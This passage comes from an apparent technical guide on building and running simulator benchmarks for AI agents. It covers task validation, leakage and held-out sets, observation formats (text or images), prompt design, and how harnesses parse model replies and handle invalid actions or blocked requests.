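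An audit of 24 runs recorded as failures in WorkArena, which checks records inside one business platform, found no wrong verdicts. That is encouraging, but a fault that affects one run in 20 would have about a 29% chance of not appearing in a sample of 24. Because the audit covered only failures, we also don't know how many recorded successes were false.

Hosting copies of websites, as WebArena did from the start and *OSWORLD 2.0* does now, protects an evaluation from most changes to the live sites, but the copies still need maintenance. *WebArena Verified* checked all 812 WebArena tasks and repaired the benchmark. *Web$hell* (2026) still had to leave out 23 of those tasks because the copy of Wikipedia they required could no longer be downloaded.

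An abstract simulator has few such dependencies, and its designers can remove difficulties they don't want to test. ARC Prize wanted to test reasoning, so it kept the display and controls simple. But a good score on such puzzles is only indirect evidence of how well an agent would do office work.

### Familiar or new to the model

A model may start with a lot of knowledge about a game. This is useful for testing whether it applies that knowledge, as with the rotten food in NetHack, but it makes learning harder to test, because the evaluator can't easily tell whether the model learned something new or recalled it.

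*ARC-AGI-3* therefore restricts its games to ideas that people have without special training, such as that objects persist, things fall, and some things pursue goals. The games use no letters, numbers, recognizable pictures such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". Their names are four-character codes, because a descriptive name might reveal the aim.

The games also have to differ from one another. To test two games, the designers compare the length of a single program that solves both with the combined length of two programs that each solve one. If the single program is at least 50% shorter, the games are probably too similar. For example, two games that each need a 200-line program would fail if a program of 200 lines or fewer could solve both, because solving the second game would take almost no extra code.

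It is harder to tell how familiar an existing game is to a model. Paglieri and colleagues suspected that Crafter's flat, tiled pictures were unlike most training images. They redrew the game in the 3D style of Minecraft, which is common on the web, without changing the rules or the decisions. The models did no better and some did slightly worse, so unfamiliar pictures were probably not the main difficulty.

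*OSWORLD 2.0* combines familiar software with unfamiliar contents. Its email site works much like Gmail, so general experience with email helps the agent, as it would at work, but the messages in the inbox are specific to the task. The site is called MailHub, partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't continue in the real Gmail by mistake.

### Hand-made or generated

The games in BALROG use procedural generation, meaning a program builds each level from random numbers. An agent is unlikely to meet the same level twice, and the evaluator can create as many as the budget allows. Paglieri and colleagues ran 25 seeds for each of five kinds of BabyAI task. But a generator varies only what its author built into it, so a thousand mazes from one program all test much the same skill.

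People can design tasks that each depend on a different idea, but this is slow. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that its designers often found it harder to think of a game than to program it, and that they were most productive when working on three or four games at once. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on people, and the published sets contain 135.

*OSWORLD 2.0* tried using a language model in place of human task designers. The model quickly produced many proposals, but their documents looked artificial, their steps were often barely related, and they overlooked other valid solutions. *OSWORLD 2.0* therefore used the proposals only as a source of ideas. About 90% of the final tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who first learned the software from tutorials and by using it.

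### Turn-based or real-time

A turn-based simulator waits for the agent's reply, but a real-time simulator keeps running, so the result also depends on how fast the model, the server and the network are.

In six *OSWORLD 2.0* tasks, the screen keeps moving. In one, the agent has to close an advertisement that drifts across a travel site before booking a hotel. The agent correctly locates the close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. If a button 20 pixels wide moves 10 pixels a second and the agent takes five seconds to reply, the button will have moved 50 pixels and the click will miss. People close the advertisement easily. The paper describes some of these tasks as structurally impossible for agents that work from separate screenshots, so a failure may reveal more about the harness than about the model's judgement.

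Ten other tasks test whether the agent notices new information. In one, a manager posts rules for purchase orders in a chat channel, then adds an exception, and later raises the budget and changes the approved supplier. Even an agent that reasons slowly can handle this by checking the channel again before it submits the order. Such changes are probably more common in office work than buttons that move. Real-time control matters more for an agent that will drive a car or catch a falling object.

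### One environment or many

An evaluator can link a drop in success to a particular change by varying a single environment, as Guruprasad and colleagues did with their mazes. Testing in a collection of environments supports broader claims, but the average score can hide how the agent did in each one.

Evaluators who combine environments should publish the score for each one as well as the average, because one faulty result can distort the average. In BALROG, the Gemini models scored zero on TextWorld because Google's API rejected the game's harmless prompts as unsafe. Paglieri and colleagues reported an average of 21.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro across the six games. Without TextWorld, it would have been 25.2%.

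### Checking a simulator before use

Li and colleagues list four qualities to check in a simulator: correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real setting. They find that only correctness has well-established tests. *ARC-AGI-3*, for example, describes a detailed procedure for testing correctness.

The software first loads each game and lets a random player take up to 50,000 steps, to catch levels that a player could win by accident. It then uses a longer run of up to 1,000,000 steps to check that random play never beats any level after the tutorial. Finally, it runs another 1,000,000 steps across all levels to detect crashes, faulty frames and inconsistent hidden states.

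A long random run without a win doesn't rule out a small chance of winning at random. If each attempt lasts 100 steps, a million steps contain 10,000 attempts. If none of them wins, the chance of a random win could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. ARC Prize's limit is 1 in 10,000, so a run of this length can't show that the limit is met, and ARC Prize also needs a more exact method.

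That method is a graph of the states a player can reach. Starting from the opening state, the software tries each available action and draws an arrow to the state that follows. If two routes lead to the same state, it merges them. It continues until it has found every state or reaches a limit on time or size. Suppose a random player is equally likely to choose any of the *k* actions available in state *s*. The chance of winning from there is

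*w*(*s*) = (1/*k*) Σ *w*(*s*′)

where the sum covers the states *s*′ that the *k* actions lead to. A win has *w* = 1 and a loss has *w* = 0. The state has to include any limit on moves or lives, because otherwise a random player could wander until it won.

If a level has five keys and only one winning sequence of five presses, a random player has a 1 in 3,125 chance of winning, which is too high. With a sequence of six presses, the chance falls to 1 in 15,625 and the level passes. If a graph is too large to complete, the evaluator can still calculate lower and upper limits on the chance of a random win by counting every unexplored branch first as a loss and then as a win.

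An agent playing at random has a 1 in 355 chance of beating the first level of LS20, one of the public games. With 100 attempts, it would beat the level about 25% of the time. ARC Prize accepts this for tutorial levels, which count least in the score.

A game that passes the random-play test can still be vulnerable to systematic search. Blind Squirrel, which came second in the 2025 trial, built its own graph of states from the frames it received, much as the designers do when they check a level. *ARC-AGI-3* discourages this kind of search by counting actions.

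The last check is for determinism, which means that the same actions from the same starting state always have the same result. Developers record winning and losing games, then replay the actions. A different result means there is a bug or hidden randomness. A match proves determinism only for the recorded games, so the long random runs are still needed to find faults elsewhere. If a simulator is meant to include chance, the evaluator has to fix the random seed before replaying a game.

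No one can draw a complete graph of a desktop computer's states, and even the starting state may vary. One task in the original OSWorld required the cursor to start on the ninth line of a document. XLANG Lab explains that the set-up code pressed the down key eight times, which worked only if the word processor had finished loading. On a slow machine, the cursor could start in the wrong place. The lab changed the set-up code to wait for the file to open.

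For *OSWORLD 2.0*, a coding agent writes tests of the scoring code, and two people independently complete each task. Several leading models then attempt the task, and the team reads their trajectories for unexpected solutions and loopholes. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the scoring code checks only the places along the way, the code would accept a driving route. The team also looks for code that rejects correct answers, for instance over harmless formatting.

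### Leakage and held-out sets

If a game is deterministic and always starts in the same state, an agent can win by replaying the actions from a recorded win. ARC Prize demonstrated this with a program that scores 100% on the public part of *ARC-AGI-3* by replaying human games. This is an extreme case of leakage, also called contamination, in which test material or its answers reach a model or its developers.

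A model can also gain an advantage by practicing on similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could work with the older ARC puzzles. A model invents new puzzles and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of repetitions, even a secret puzzle may closely resemble something in the training data.

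ARC Prize found evidence that Gemini 3 Deep Think was already familiar with ARC when it tested the model on ARC-AGI-2. The puzzle files store each colour as a digit. The prompt did not mention ARC or explain which digit meant which colour, and this can't be worked out from the grids. Yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which both match ARC's code. Someone who knew the ten colours but guessed their digits would get both right once in 90 tries on average.

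This is strong evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material. Google may not have included it deliberately, since the puzzles and programs for solving them are widely available online. The evidence also does not show that the training data included any private answers, or how much the exposure to ARC raised Gemini's score.

Procedural generation prevents a model from relying on memorized levels, but a developer with the same generator can train the model on millions of new ones. A high score on BALROG could therefore come from practice at its six games, which matters less if the evaluator only wants to know how well the model plays them.

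ARC Prize relies mainly on held-out games, which it divides into groups by who can see them:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | shows people and developers the format |
| Semi-private | 55 | tests commercial models through their providers' servers |
| Fully private | 55 | decides the competition |

The semi-private games carry a small risk of leakage because the provider's servers receive every frame. ARC Prize shares the fully private set with very few partners. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanisms, so practice on the public set should help less. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas *ARC-AGI-3* has more than four private games for every public one. The official leaderboard leaves out public-set scores.

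Mistakes are harder to find in a private task set, because everyone but the evaluator has to trust the evaluator's own checks. Outside institutions reported about 300 problems in OSWorld because they could inspect and run its tasks.

*OSWORLD 2.0* makes all of its tasks, websites and recorded trajectories public. Anyone can look for errors, but developers can also train on the material, and the paper warns that agents may learn to exploit quirks of the copied sites. Agents can also use the open web during an episode, so they could search for the published tasks. Dong and colleagues suggest that self-hosted simulators allow connections only to approved addresses, and that evaluators record the version of every task, environment and scoring program.

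An evaluator who uses a public simulator can also make a small held-out set from it. For the expense task, the evaluator could change the names, receipts and bank records in the starting files, update the scoring code to match, and have a person confirm that the task still works. If an agent does much worse on the changed tasks than on equally difficult originals, its published score probably depends partly on leakage.

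## Deciding what the model is shown and how it is prompted

A harness can present the same simulator state as prose, an ASCII map, an image, or an image with a description. It also determines how many past turns the model sees and how much the prompt explains about the task. None of this changes the simulator, but in one maze study the same three models solved between 5 and 30 of 45 episodes depending on such choices.

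### Four forms of observation

Prose descriptions suit language models, but a program has to generate them. The harness that Paglieri and colleagues use describes a room with phrases such as "a wall 5 steps ahead". The program has already found the wall and measured the distance, so the test does not cover those steps. Prose also conveys floor plans poorly, and for NetHack and MiniHack they add a map made of text characters.

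A symbolic map shows where everything is, but the model receives it as one long string, row after row. In a 64 × 64 grid like those in *ARC-AGI-3*, a cell and the one directly below it are 64 places apart in the string. A text map can also take many more tokens than an image. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such a grid takes about 4,000 tokens as text and about 308 as a picture 512 pixels wide.

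Models sometimes find a text version of an image harder to read than the image itself. Wang and colleagues made text versions of four visual tasks, including an equation built from matchsticks. All four models they tested did much better on the equation when shown the picture, probably because the text version drew each digit out of irregularly spaced characters.

A model given an image may misread it before making any decision. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents adapt household plans to what they see, for example by washing a mug if it is dirty. The simulator draws a held object floating at the bottom of the picture, where it can look as if it is lying on the table, so the benchmark superimposes a translucent hand. When the hand was removed and the prompt explained that held objects float, GLM-4.6V's success rate fell from 30.6% to 15.7% and Kimi-K2.5's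 from 68.8% to 61.4%, although the tasks and correct decisions were the same.

When Han and colleagues redrew the *ARC-AGI-3* games in three dimensions without changing the rules, their agent's score dropped from 99 to 84 out of 100.

Showing the model both an image and text gives it two ways to find the same information. This is often sensible, but a high score then doesn't show that the model can use the image. Evaluators can check this by removing the images. Zhang and colleagues rejected any environment that an agent could complete without images, and found that the text of a web page was enough for many browsing tasks.

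### Past turns and instructions

The harness can show the model earlier observations as text, images or a summary, either in one message or as a chat that includes the model's earlier replies. An agent given too little history has to guess where it has been, but a very long history also tests whether the model can find the relevant part.

Instructions range from one sentence to a rulebook with worked examples. The *AsgardBench* prompt lists every object and action, explains that the agent can clean a mug only when the mug is in the sink and the agent is holding a sponge, tells the model to check what it is holding, and includes three examples. With less explanation, the benchmark would partly measure how well a model guesses the conventions of this particular kitchen. *ARC-AGI-3*, by contrast, is meant to test how well a model works out an environment's conventions.

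Models can also have trouble continuing to apply the advice in a long prompt. In NetHack, Paglieri and colleagues saw characters die from overeating even though the prompt included a warning against it.

### A sweep of twelve protocols

Guruprasad and colleagues measured many of these choices one at a time before their main evaluation. They used 15 mazes that were not among the 50 in the main test. The three models they later evaluated, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B, each attempted every maze under 12 conditions, for 45 episodes per condition and 540 in total.

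In the baseline condition, the prompt gives the task, the available actions and the positions of the keys, doors and switches, but doesn't explain how they work. It includes a picture of the current maze with a text description, pictures of the three previous states, and one worked example of a completed maze. Directions are relative to the way the agent faces, so it turns left or right and moves forward. The model replies with one action, and each prompt starts a new conversation. Every other condition changes one of these things.

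| Change from the baseline | Episodes solved, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Instructions cut to the task and the actions ("minimal") | 27 |
| Instructions extended to explain each mechanism ("verbose") | 25 |
| Worked example removed | 25 |
| Model plans several steps per turn | 20 |
| Model gives the whole sequence of actions in one reply | 11 |
| Earlier pictures replaced by a text summary | 17 |
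| Earlier pictures removed, current picture only | 14 |
| History sent as a chat over three turns | 15 |
| Compass directions instead of left, right and forward | 12 |
| Text description of the current state removed | 5 |
| Extended reasoning turned on | 30 |

Some of these differences could be luck. If the true success rate is 60%, the number of episodes solved out of 45 typically varies by about three either way, so a gap of fewer than about nine between two conditions is weak evidence of a real difference. The gaps for extended reasoning, planning a few steps ahead, and the changes to the instructions and the worked example are all smaller than that.

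The picture showed the whole maze even without the text description, but the models must have relied heavily on the words. They did better when they had the description and committed to an entire route in advance (11 solves) than when they moved one step at a time with pictures alone (5 solves).

The more steps a model had to commit to at once, the fewer mazes it solved. This fits the idea that models do better when they see the result of one action before choosing the next. *CheeseBench* (2026), which gives models text versions of rodent neuroscience experiments, similarly found that 16 steps were too many to plan without feedback.

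The three rows about history show that earlier pictures help, and that the way the harness delivers them matters. Compass directions reduced the number of solves by 15. This is surprising because they would seem natural on an overhead map, and the paper doesn't explain the drop. An evaluator who treated the choice as a matter of taste could have lost more than half the solves without noticing.

Guruprasad and colleagues chose the weakest observation condition in the sweep for their main test. They turned extended reasoning on, used the minimal instructions and removed the text description of the current state. They wanted to test whether a model can work out what an action did by comparing the pictures before and after it. Many real interfaces also return only a picture. The ranking of the conditions was stable across the three models, so they used one protocol for all.

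This choice is defensible for that purpose, and they warn that the main result, 6 solves in 150 episodes, describes performance with images only. But a model can fail because it misread the picture or because it drew the wrong conclusion from a picture it read correctly, and the score doesn't separate the two. They plan a text version of the mazes to distinguish these causes.

The sweep also never tested the final combination. Extra instructions made little difference when the model had the text description, but they might matter more without it, for instance by identifying the unlabelled circle on the floor as a switch.

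### Text or images in other simulators

In 2024, Paglieri and colleagues tested models on BALROG's games with text alone and with the same text plus a picture of the current state. Adding the picture lowered GPT-4o's average progress from 32.3% to 22.6% and Llama 3.2 90B's from 27.3% to 21.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 32.6% to 35.5%, a gain they attribute partly to the model's training in computer use. To save money, they included only one picture per turn and gave the rest of the history in words, which may have limited some models' performance.

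Only the text averages include TextWorld, which has no pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro's faulty zero on that game therefore lowers only its text average, which accounts for nearly all of its apparent improvement with images, from 21.0% to 25.8%.

In household and robot simulators, how much images help an agent depends on the task. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed the images from two models' input in four kinds of task.

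| Success rate | GPT-4o, with images | GPT-4o, without | GPT-4o mini, with images | GPT-4o mini, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, ALFRED | 56.3% | 58.0% | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| Household tasks, Habitat | 59.0% | 56.0% | 32.7% | 36.7% |
| Navigation | 57.7% | 17.4% | 32.8% | 8.3% |
| Robot arm | 28.9% | 16.2% | 4.8% | 6.6% |

In the ALFRED tasks, a single action can be "find an apple", and the simulator does the searching and walking. When an action fails, the simulator returns an error message with the reason. An agent without images can therefore rely on these messages and general knowledge of kitchens. In the navigation tasks, an agent without images has to steer in small steps towards an object it can't see, and GPT-4o loses most of its score. The prompt for the robot arm includes estimated object positions, which is probably why GPT-4o could still complete some of those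 tasks without images.

Tupini and colleagues designed their kitchen tasks to prevent this. The harness still places the agent in front of each object, but the right plan depends on details that only the picture shows, and the basic protocol reports only whether an action succeeded or failed. Without images, Claude Opus 4.5's completion rate fell from 76.5% to 36.1% and GPT-5.2's from 71.3% to 25.0%. Claude still completed more than a third of the tasks, presumably because a standard plan works when the dishes happen to be clean.

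Informative error messages can easily turn a benchmark meant to test vision into a test of how well a model uses those messages. Qwen3-VL completed 32.4% of the tasks when it was given images and basic feedback, but 38.3% when it was given no images and more informative messages, such as one saying that the mug must be in the sink.

Those comparisons add or remove information along with the pictures. The text versions made by Wang and colleagues are a fairer test of format, because the text and the pictures show the same state. GPT-5 did better with text on most of the four tasks, and its success rate was often three or four times its rate with pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with text on one task, worse on another and about the same on the other two. The two open-weight models did badly with both formats.

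At the other extreme, a text observation can contain the answer to a problem that a camera image would leave the agent to solve. In navigation tests in *SimWorld Studio* (2026), the text gave the distance and direction to the goal. With only those numbers, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in half of the new episodes, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none. These results are better evidence of how well the models follow a bearing than of how text and image observations compare.

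The most recent evidence suggests that text is not always easier for models than images. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 on the public *ARC-AGI-3* games in the official test, which used text grids, and 47.32 when Han and colleagues gave it images instead. The second score comes from their own run, so the images may not be the only difference. They made a cleaner comparison inside their finished harness, which lets the model look back at earlier frames and enlarge parts of them. Text grids and images gave similar scores there, but with grids the model needed slightly more actions and used 71.9 million tokens per game, compared with 30.7 million with images.

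This contradicts the maze sweep less directly than it seems to. The maze description helps the model by stating the current situation in words, whereas the *ARC-AGI-3* grid is a table of colour codes in which the model still has to find the objects. The models and harnesses also differ. But the rule that evaluators should prefer text, which was based on 2024 models, no longer holds for the best agents.

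Evaluators also have to choose an image size. Yang and colleagues got better results on the robot arm with images 500 pixels square than with 300 or 700. Han and colleagues found that 256 pixels did about as well as 512, that 128 was too few, and that 1,024 cost more without improving results.

### How much of the past to show

Including a few past turns in the prompt usually helps, but including many can hurt performance. Wang and colleagues compared prompts with the current turn only, two turns, four turns and the full history. On average, the models did best with up to about four turns and worse with the full history. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept improving with a longer history in a flat maze, as did GPT-5 in a task where it had to learn how far each command would move a matchstick.

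*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) had models steer a simulated human body through a house to find a piece of furniture or other object, walk to it and, for some objects, sit down. The study varied how much history one model, Gemma-4-31B, was shown over 100 episodes. The agent reached its target in 11% of episodes with no written record of past steps and in 27% with a record of ten steps. Longer records, up to 100 steps, made no clear difference (26% to 28%). With the ten-step record, showing two pictures instead of one gave 31%, but showing ten gave only 13%.

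The agent saw its target in 65% of episodes without a history and 58% with one. It seems to have needed the history to act on seeing the target rather than to find it.

In the same study, the rate of successful sitting fell from 18.9% with a 10-step record to 7.5% with a 20-step record. These percentages match 10 and 4 successes in 53 episodes, a sample small enough that chance could explain much of the drop.

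The best history length also varies between models. *EngiWorld* (2026), which tests agents on professional engineering software, compared histories of 5, 10 and 15 turns for three models and recommends setting the length separately for each model. Tupini and colleagues tested eight models both with the current picture alone and with the picture from before the last action added. Four did better with the earlier picture and four, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did better without it, although the researchers concluded that adding it helps.

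Using the same length for every model may therefore favour some of them. If the length is tuned for each model, the evaluation compares tuned agents rather than models under identical conditions. Either approach can be reasonable, but evaluators need to tell readers which one they used.

### Wording and layout

The best-known warning about prompt format comes from question sets. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changes in format that should not matter could shift a model's score by up to 76 percentage points, according to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025).

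That was an extreme case with older models, and larger models may be less sensitive. *PromptResponse* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four formats, plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML. The choice of format mattered less for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, and no format was best everywhere.

Prompt wording can still change scores. In *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of tests in Finnish, different prompts gave similar scores on many tasks, but on one reading test the average score across all models ranged from about 37% to 57% depending on the prompt. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) found that changing the prompt shifted scores by 0.1 to 0.2 on some datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by almost nothing on others. A wording that raised scores on one dataset could lower them on another.

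Studies of agents have mostly varied what a prompt contains rather than its punctuation or layout, so they offer no good counterpart to the figure of 76 points. Changes in content can still have large effects. Yang and colleagues normally gave models ten worked examples in the household tasks. Without them, GPT-4o's success rate on the basic ALFRED tasks fell from 64% to around 40%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 72% to about the same level. In the humanoid tests, Siyao and colleagues normally asked the model to state an intermediate aim, such as turning before sitting, before it chose each movement. Without that step, the agent still reached its targets about as often but never sat down successfully.

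These results conflict with the maze sweep, where the minimal, standard and verbose prompts gave 27, 27 and 25 solves and removing the worked example reduced solves by only two. Guruprasad and colleagues' conclusion that prompt content barely matters is too broad, even for their own data. Those comparisons changed how much the instructions explained but not their layout. When the researchers changed the vocabulary for directions or sent the history as a chat, the models solved about half as many mazes.

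The effect may have been small because the models were newer than those in most of the other studies, and their developers may have trained them on many styles of instruction. All three prompt conditions also included the text description and the worked example, which may already have shown what keys and doors do. Finally, with only 45 episodes each, two prompts that each led to 27 solves could still differ by as much as 20 percentage points in their true success rates, so an effect as large as the one in the Finnish reading test could have gone unnoticed.

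### Fixing the protocol before the test

An evaluator should start from the claim the test is meant to support. If a company's agent will work from screenshots, the test should use screenshots. If the aim is to find out how well a model plans, a text description keeps errors in reading images from being mistaken for poor planning. Someone who needs to know the most an agent could do, for instance because the task is dangerous, should look for the protocol under which it performs best.

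The next step is to compare the candidate protocols on separate tasks of the same kind. Suppose an evaluator instead tries 12 protocols on the 45 tasks of the main test and reports the best score. Even if all 12 have a true success rate of 60%, the best score will on average be about 32 tasks, or 71%, by chance.

The sweep should change one field at a time, as in the maze study, and then test the chosen combination as a whole. It should include a condition without images, to show whether the agent uses them, and a few prompts that differ only in layout. If different models perform best under different conditions, the evaluator has to choose between one protocol for all models and one tuned for each. The evaluator should then keep the protocol fixed and publish the exact prompts and the sweep results.

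A single score under a fixed protocol still doesn't show how much the result depends on that protocol. To account for wording, the Russian benchmark spreads its questions evenly over several prompts and reports the average. An evaluator can do the same with episodes and also report the lowest and highest results among the prompts. Some of that range will be noise, since three equally good prompts with 45 episodes each would typically show a gap of five or six solves between the best and the worst.

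For larger choices, such as text or images, each result should appear separately because an average would hide what readers most need to know. In the 2024 game tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored level when given text alone but 13 points apart with images. The maze study could have offered a similar comparison by also running the 50 main mazes with the text description, which would have taken another 150 episodes.

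## Turning the model's reply into an action

The harness has to find an action in each of the model's replies and decide what to do when it can't. How it does both can change how far an agent gets, but the final score rarely shows the effect.

### From free text to a fixed list

The loosest method lets the model answer in ordinary words, then searches the reply for the name of an action. Paglieri and colleagues' harness prompts the model for its next action as a plain-language string. This puts few demands on the model, but the parser can misread the reply. Suppose the model in the text maze writes, "There is a wall above me, so I won't go up. I'll go right." A parser that takes the first direction word will send "up" to the simulator. The log will show an agent that walks into walls, and nobody will notice the mistake without reading the reply.

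A marked field makes such mistakes less likely. The maze harness looks for a box. Others look for a line that begins with a fixed word, or for JSON, a notation that labels each item of data. The parser in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) expects JSON with a tool name and its arguments. It removes any formatting marks around the reply and tries to read the whole reply as JSON. If that fails, it takes the first complete JSON object. It could still pick the wrong action if the model considers one action in its reasoning and then chooses another. *Continual-ARC* (2026) reduces this risk by asking for exactly one JSON action on the last line.

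The answer field can also be readable but contain the wrong content. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol written advice that an automatic method had tuned for a smaller model. Its score on questions about supplied passages fell from 62.0% to 13.6%, although the share of replies containing a correct answer fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. The model had filled the answer field with a worksheet of facts. The harness could report formatting errors and allow another try, but these replies had no formatting errors.

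With a native tool call, the harness registers each action as a function through the model provider's software, and the model returns a function name and arguments separately from its other text. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for 34 browser games. Native calls let each model use the format its developer trained it on, but they also make the provider's software part of the test, and if that software repairs a malformed call, the evaluator may not know.

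*GameWorld* offers one set of functions for keyboard and mouse controls and another for named game actions such as "jump", which a fixed table converts into key presses. Five models played with both, and their average progress differed by less than two points between the two sets. For these models, at least, difficulty producing the right key press or coordinates does not explain the low scores.

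In the strictest method, the model chooses an action by number from a list of legal actions. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), invalid actions were common when the model had to write out the action and the page element it applied to, and much rarer when it chose an action by its identifier. But the list also reveals information about the current state. If "open the door" is missing, the agent learns that the door is locked without trying it. The list also prevents illegal moves even when an agent picks at random.

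The evaluator also has to decide how many actions a reply may contain. Guruprasad and colleagues' models solved fewer mazes when they planned several steps at a time. Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *VeriWorld*, found the opposite in first-person mazes. With the same limit on total moves, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 57% of 30 mazes when it gave one move per reply and 93% when it gave three to six. The two studies differ in their models, views and instructions, so it isn't clear which difference explains the opposite results. An evaluator therefore can't assume that allowing one action per reply is neutral.

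### Four failures behind one score

An agent that never reaches the goal may have failed in any of these ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Failure | Example in the text maze | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable reply | the reasoning stops before the boxed direction | format, length limit or parser |
| Illegal action | "up" when there is a wall above | misread state or unknown rule |
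| Legal but useless action | stepping back and forth between two cells | poor exploration or memory |
| Refusal or block | the model declines to play, or the provider returns an error | the model's training or the provider's filter |

In the Minesweeper environment of *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), the agent uncovers cells on a six-by-six board with six hidden mines. An unreadable reply, a cell outside the board and an exploded mine all end the episode with the same result, "Error", so the number of errors alone cannot distinguish reckless play from a formatting mistake such as a missing bracket. Uncovering a cell that is already open is legal but wastes a turn.

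Ouyang and colleagues record the first two failures separately. A reply counts as "no tool call" when it contains nothing the harness can execute, for instance because the model's reasoning reached the length limit before it finished the call. A reply counts as "out of space" when the call is readable but not allowed, such as a mouse click in a keyboard-only game, or `craft_a_workbench()`, which is a sensible idea but not a single action in the game. A higher length limit might fix the truncated call, but it would not make `craft_a_workbench()` a valid action.

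Whether an action is illegal or just useless depends on the simulator. In the text maze, walking into a wall returns an error message. In Guruprasad and colleagues' picture mazes, the same move is legal but changes nothing, and the model must compare two pictures to notice. Models that can't do this may repeat the move indefinitely. In its failed episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 drove into a wall in 91% of the last 30 actions.

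Useless actions can be very common even when every reply is readable. Across the 150 main episodes, the three models tried 220 times to pick something up and got a key 27 times. They tried to operate a door or switch 132 times, and 115 of those attempts changed nothing. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, 34% of actions left the web page unchanged. A few such actions may be reasonable experiments, so their count is a reason to read the trajectories rather than a measure of error.

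### Refusals and blocked requests

The simulator receives no action if the model refuses to give one or if the provider's software blocks the request, which may happen before the model answers. A block, however, gives no information about how well the model plays.

Both Gemini models scored zero on TextWorld in BALROG because a content filter blocked them, and Paglieri and colleagues include those zeros in the averages. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 21.0%, but a perfect TextWorld score would have raised that to 37.7%. The best model in the text-only test averaged 32.6%, so the filter may have kept Gemini 1.5 Pro from ranking first.

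Whether zero is the right score depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A company that plans to use the model through the same service will face the same filter, so it should count the blocked game as a failure. Someone comparing the models' abilities should leave TextWorld out for every model or treat the blocked score as unknown. Removing it only for Gemini would make the comparison unfair, because TextWorld may be easier or harder than the remaining games.

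A harness can easily hide the fact that the provider blocked a request. If it treats the provider's error as an unreadable reply and substitutes a default action, the trajectory will show an agent that stands still for a hundred turns. The log should therefore record the provider's error code separately from the model's text.

### What to do with an invalid action

The harshest rule for a missing or invalid action is to end the episode, as Minesweeper does. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of social games, gives the whole episode a score of zero. A milder rule is to take no action, so that the agent loses a turn, as in the text maze. The harness can also prompt the model again, with or without explaining the error.

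Paglieri and colleagues combine several of these in a way that other evaluators could copy. When an action is invalid, their harness reports this to the agent, carries out a default action so that the game continues, and logs the event for later analysis. The default needs some care because it is "do nothing" in some games but a move such as "north" in others. In Sokoban, such a move could push a box into a corner, and the agent would have to continue from there even though it did not choose the move.

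Suppose that 2% of a model's replies are unreadable, that an episode lasts 50 turns, and that each reply fails independently of the others.

| Rule | Result over 50 turns |
|---|---|
| End the episode | 36% of episodes get through all 50 turns (0.98⁵⁰) |
| Do nothing | the agent loses one turn per episode on average (50 × 0.02) |
| Retry once | 2% of episodes contain a turn with no readable reply |
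| Retry up to twice | 0.04% of episodes contain such a turn |

With two retries, a turn fails only if three replies in a row are unreadable, which happens with probability 0.02³, or 8 in a million. A model that would otherwise complete every task would score 36% under the first rule and almost 100% with two retries.

Doing nothing for a turn, like making a wrong move in a maze, does less harm when the episode has turns to spare. If the task needs all 50 turns, the success rate is again 36%, but if it needs only 48, the rate rises to 92%. A lost turn may do more harm in a game where monsters keep moving.

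In practice, failures are seldom independent. Many harnesses set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, to zero, so resending the same prompt usually produces the same unreadable reply. Suppose half of the unreadable replies recur on every retry. Then one turn in a hundred still fails after any number of retries, and if a failed turn ends the episode, only about 61% of episodes run to completion.

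An error message changes the prompt and gives the model something to correct. Jin and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on questions that required several Wikipedia searches. In one condition, a page of written advice led the model to repeat malformed actions until it ran out of turns, which lowered its score by 22 points. When the harness reported each malformed action as an error and allowed up to three retries, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Of the 221 attempts that changed from failure to success, 215 followed such a report. Jin and colleagues did not test the messages and retries separately, so we don't know how much each contributed.

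Error messages help much less with failures that don't produce a visible error. On short questions about a passage, the same harness fixed 77% of the failures that showed an error signal and 1.3% of those that did not. In a payment task, the agent paid without meeting a required condition, but the software accepted the payment, so the harness had no error to report.

Another problem is that messages about illegal actions can teach the agent the task. "Your reply contained no action" only explains the format, but "The mug must be in the sink" gives away a rule of the kitchen. Tupini and colleagues found that messages of the second kind could help a model more than pictures. An evaluator who wants to test whether agents can discover the rules should explain format errors fully and say as little as possible about illegal moves.

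The budget should also account for retries. *ARC-AGI-3* counts neither reasoning steps nor retries inside the model as actions, but each retry still takes time and costs money, so the log should record it.

### How often it happens

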